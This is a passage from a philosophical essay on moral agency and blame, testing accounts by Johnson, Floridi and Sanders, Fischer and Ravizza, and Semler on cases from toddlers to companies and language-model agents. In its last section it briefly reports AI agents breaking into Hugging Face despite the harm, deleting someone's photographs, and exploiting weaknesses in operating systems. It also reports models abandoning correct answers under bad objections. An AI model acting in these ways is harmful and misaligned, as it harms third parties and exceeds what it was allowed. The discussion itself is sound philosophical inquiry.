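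They also recognise what they call a "demarcation problem". A rule that keeps machines out of moral practices may also exclude some human beings who belong in them, and a rule that includes all the right human beings may also admit machines that don't belong. They say they are unsure how serious this problem is. Anyone who tests a definition on easy cases faces the same difficulty, so their approach moves the difficulty without solving it.

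When people are unsure whether something is a moral agent, Behdadi and Munthe think it better to mistakenly include it than to exclude a real moral agent. The same advice about moral patients is persuasive, since a mistake may cause somebody pain. It is less persuasive about blame, because if people wrongly blame a program, the managers who installed it may escape blame and the victims may get no compensation. People can still restrain a program that they have wrongly refused to blame.

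Semler answers that confusion about a concept is a reason to clarify it rather than drop it. She is also wary of letting human relationships decide a being's status. People now keep pigs as pets and think more highly of them than they used to. They can form these bonds because pigs are intelligent and able to learn, which was already true when people only ate them. This is a good reply to the view that relationships create moral status, but it has less force against Behdadi and Munthe, who want ethical arguments about how to treat machines and do not say that affection should settle the matter.

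### Responding to reasons

The three conditions derived from blame are close to an existing theory that responsible agents are those that respond to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known version in their 1998 book "Responsibility and Control". They ask whether the process that led to an action would have produced a different action if there had been different reasons.

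Sara finds a wallet and keeps the money. To decide whether she is responsible, Fischer and Ravizza would keep the way she made up her mind the same and change the facts, so that, for example, the owner needs the money for medicine. If Sara would have seen this as a reason to return the wallet, and would have returned it in at least some such cases, her decision was responsive to reasons. Someone with an irresistible compulsion to steal would have kept the money whatever the facts were.

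Fischer and Ravizza ask more of an agent's ability to recognise reasons than of its readiness to act on them. Sara must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and understandable pattern, but she need not act on them often. This explains why weakness is a poor excuse, since a man who sees that he should return a wallet and keeps it anyway is still to blame.

They call this ability guidance control. They distinguish it from regulative control, which includes the power to do something else in exactly the same circumstances, and deny that responsibility requires that power. Semler uses "regulative control" differently, to mean the ability to change one's decisions in the light of reasons. A deterministic computer program always does the same thing in exactly the same circumstances, but it might still do something different if the reasons were different. The theory therefore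 doesn't require Johnson's non-deterministic freedom. People who think determinism rules out responsibility will reject the theory, but they will have to reject it for human beings as well.

Fischer and Ravizza add that the process must be the agent's own. Roughly, she must have come to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly blame. This helps explain why Maria is not to blame the morning after her secret operation, since she has had no chance to take ownership of her new way of deciding. The requirement concerns an agent's history but not who made the agent, so a machine could in principle meet it.

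A smoke alarm responds only to particles in the air, not to reasons, even though smoke is a good reason to wake people up. It stays silent if someone shouts "Fire!" and still goes off when the smoke comes from burnt toast and everyone is already awake in the kitchen. A person who treats the danger as a reason can learn of it in many ways and can tell when the reason no longer applies. This flexibility is a matter of degree, so the theory will have borderline cases.

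### Companies and the people inside them

Companies are a useful test because they are neither humans nor machines. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book "Group Agency" that some groups are agents. Such a group has states that represent how things are and states that motivate it, and it can act on both. It can also be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the options and get evidence about them, and has enough control to choose.

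Their case depends on showing that a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments. Three directors have agreed to recall a toy only if it is dangerous and a recall would work. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks the toy is dangerous but a recall would fail, and the third thinks a recall would work but the toy is safe. Two of the three believe each claim, so a company that votes on each claim separately will recall the toy, even though only one director thinks it should.

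Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, gives a real example of why people might want to blame a group. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone on board. Somebody had changed the route in the autopilot, and nobody had told the pilot. Pilots usually heard about such changes informally before takeoff, but nobody had the job of telling them. On Baddorf's account, investigators concluded that no employee, whether on duty that day or involved in designing the system, was responsible for the crash.

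Baddorf still denies that a company can be accountable. He thinks that only a being with a mind can be accountable, that a mind needs a core of conscious experience, and that companies have none. By "accountable" he means that it makes sense to feel a kind of anger meant to make the wrongdoer realise what they have done. He allows that it can be fitting to despise a company's character or be disappointed by its judgments. His argument would also exclude a machine that had no capacity for experience. The argument is not circular, because he developed it for companies and supports it with a theory of mind that has nothing to do with who deserves blame. But anyone who doubts that theory can doubt his conclusion.

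Companies contain conscious people, which is a difficulty for defenders of machines. When a company understands that its toy could choke a child, some of its employees understand this, and they know what it is like to be frightened or in pain. The company's structure may explain why it reached a decision that most of its directors opposed, but not how anything came to understand the danger. List and Pettit do not mention consciousness in their conditions, and a machine could perhaps meet them, but the fact that companies do is not evidence that a machine with no people inside it would.

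### Seven cases

The table applies four accounts to seven cases. A verdict is marked "evidence" if findings about the case settle it, "definition" if the choice of words or of a level of abstraction settles it, and "open" if nothing has settled it yet. The column for Johnson applies her five conditions for action without the requirement of non-deterministic freedom, which nobody can test for. With that requirement, even the adult's case would be open.

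| | Johnson's five conditions | Floridi and Sanders | Responding to moral reasons | Semler's four capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes (evidence) | Yes (evidence) | Yes (evidence) | Yes (evidence) |
| Toddler | Yes (evidence) | Yes (evidence) | No (evidence) | No (evidence) |
| Person with psychopathy | Yes (evidence) | Yes (evidence) | Open | Open |
| Dog | Open | Yes (evidence) | No (evidence) | No (evidence) |
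| Company | Open | Yes (evidence) | Open | Open |
| Landmine | No (evidence) | No (evidence) | No (evidence) | No (evidence) |
| Language-model agent of 2026 | No on Johnson's use of "mental" (definition), otherwise open | Yes or no, depending on the level (definition) | Open | Open |

The landmine is the easiest case, because anyone who takes it apart can see that it responds only to pressure.

A toddler who pulls her brother's hair on purpose meets Johnson's conditions. The conditions therefore cannot separate toddlers from adults, and an account of answerability needs more. Semler requires moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding as well as the capacity to act.

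Verdicts about children also depend on how demanding the response is. Nailer draws on psychological research to argue that basic moral agency begins at around 18 months, when children start to pretend and to recognise themselves in mirrors. He takes these as signs of the mental abilities needed to have desires about other people's minds. He thinks children can guide their conduct by moral reasons no earlier than about three and a half. So a two-year-old may deserve a cross look but not a demand to justify herself. Nailer calls these ages tentative, and children develop at different rates.

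He also thinks that a few animal species may have basic moral agency, but that only humans can guide their conduct by moral reasons. If he is right, a dog that steals a child's sausage is not to blame in the sense that matters to Johnson. Whether the dog meets her conditions for action depends on whether beliefs require language, which is unsettled.

Psychopathy is a hard case because the evidence supports more than one description. Semler discusses a distinction between working out what another person feels and sharing the feeling. Psychopaths are often good at working out feelings but poor at sharing them. If responding to moral reasons requires only knowing that a victim is suffering and being able to act on that knowledge, many psychopaths could respond and choose not to. If it also requires being able to see the suffering as important, perhaps they cannot. More research could show what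 a particular person can do, but philosophers would still have to decide which of these abilities blame requires.

The company's entries are open in three columns for a different reason. People dispute whether the relevant beliefs and reasons belong to the company or only to its staff. They agree that companies learn, change course and cause harm, which is all that Floridi and Sanders require.

### What the evidence shows about language-model agents

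A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, remember and use tools. *Artificial Persons* says these agents reason competently in many fields and pursue long tasks with little guidance. One of its examples is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found and exploited serious weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, usually after only an initial instruction to look for one.

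This is good evidence that such agents can pursue a goal, and Floridi and Sanders's first two properties, interactivity and autonomy, are easy to find in them. Whether they have the third, adaptability, depends on whether one examines the whole agent or only its underlying model. An agent that keeps notes on its mistakes appears to learn over a long task, but the model's settings may not change. Floridi's matchboxes could also be described in these two ways, and in neither case would further study of the device show which description to use.

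Johnson's conditions leave more to discover, unless "mental" simply means "not in a computer". The 2025 experiments on implanted beliefs and planned rhymes are relevant evidence but do not settle whether a model has beliefs or intendings in the full sense.

Semler argues in detail that language models do not act for moral reasons. Developers train them partly by having people rank their answers, so that the models produce more of what people prefer. She suspects that when ChatGPT declines to repeat a racist stereotype, the effective reason is that people gave low marks to answers that repeated such stereotypes. She compares ChatGPT to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is not a moral reason.

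The comparison raises the right question but doesn't settle it for every model. Parents also shape children with praise and scolding, and many of them grow up to care about other people for their own sake. Semler replies that children learn to reflect on moral principles, whereas models trained this way don't seem to. That is a claim about what models can do after training, so only tests of the models can support it.

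The tests she cites gave mixed results. Researchers at Microsoft gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure moral development. It presents dilemmas and asks which considerations matter most. GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students. Semler replies that its training text probably contained similar material, and that listing a moral reason is not the same as acting on it. Another study from 2023 found that models often answered difficult questions correctly and then abandoned their answers when a user raised a bad objection, which they should have been less likely to do if they understood the answers.

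She also mentions a study in which models' moral and legal judgments were similar to people's but differed systematically. A neutral criterion requires an agent to respond to moral reasons, but not exactly as people do, so these differences would count against a model only if they showed that it was overlooking something important.

All these studies examined models from 2023 and 2024. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the earlier reasoning failures do not show that current agents lack moral understanding. *Artificial Persons*, published in July 2026, still concludes that current agents lack the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing in life. It suggests that these are unlikely to develop unless someone deliberately designs a system to have them. This is an informed judgment about how the systems work, but it isn't based on tests of how they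 respond to moral reasons.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face shows why such a test would be needed. The harm to the company was a reason to stop, but the agents that took part did not. They may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it without treating it as a reason, or treated it as a reason and gone ahead anyway. In the last case they would resemble a burglar, who is a moral agent. The break-in alone does not distinguish these possibilities. Trials like those with the stranger's photographs might, because they would show whether harm to somebody else ever changes what an agent does.

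Even a clear result would leave open what exactly had passed. *Artificial Persons* points out that a single run of a language model may last only a few minutes, while the capacities it discusses belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life. If an agent deletes the photographs on Monday and its run ends that afternoon, the woman who complains on Tuesday may be talking to a new run of the same model. The new run could read Monday's notes and explain why the photographs are gone. Whether it would be answering for its own action depends on what would make the two runs the same agent, which none of the four accounts explains.
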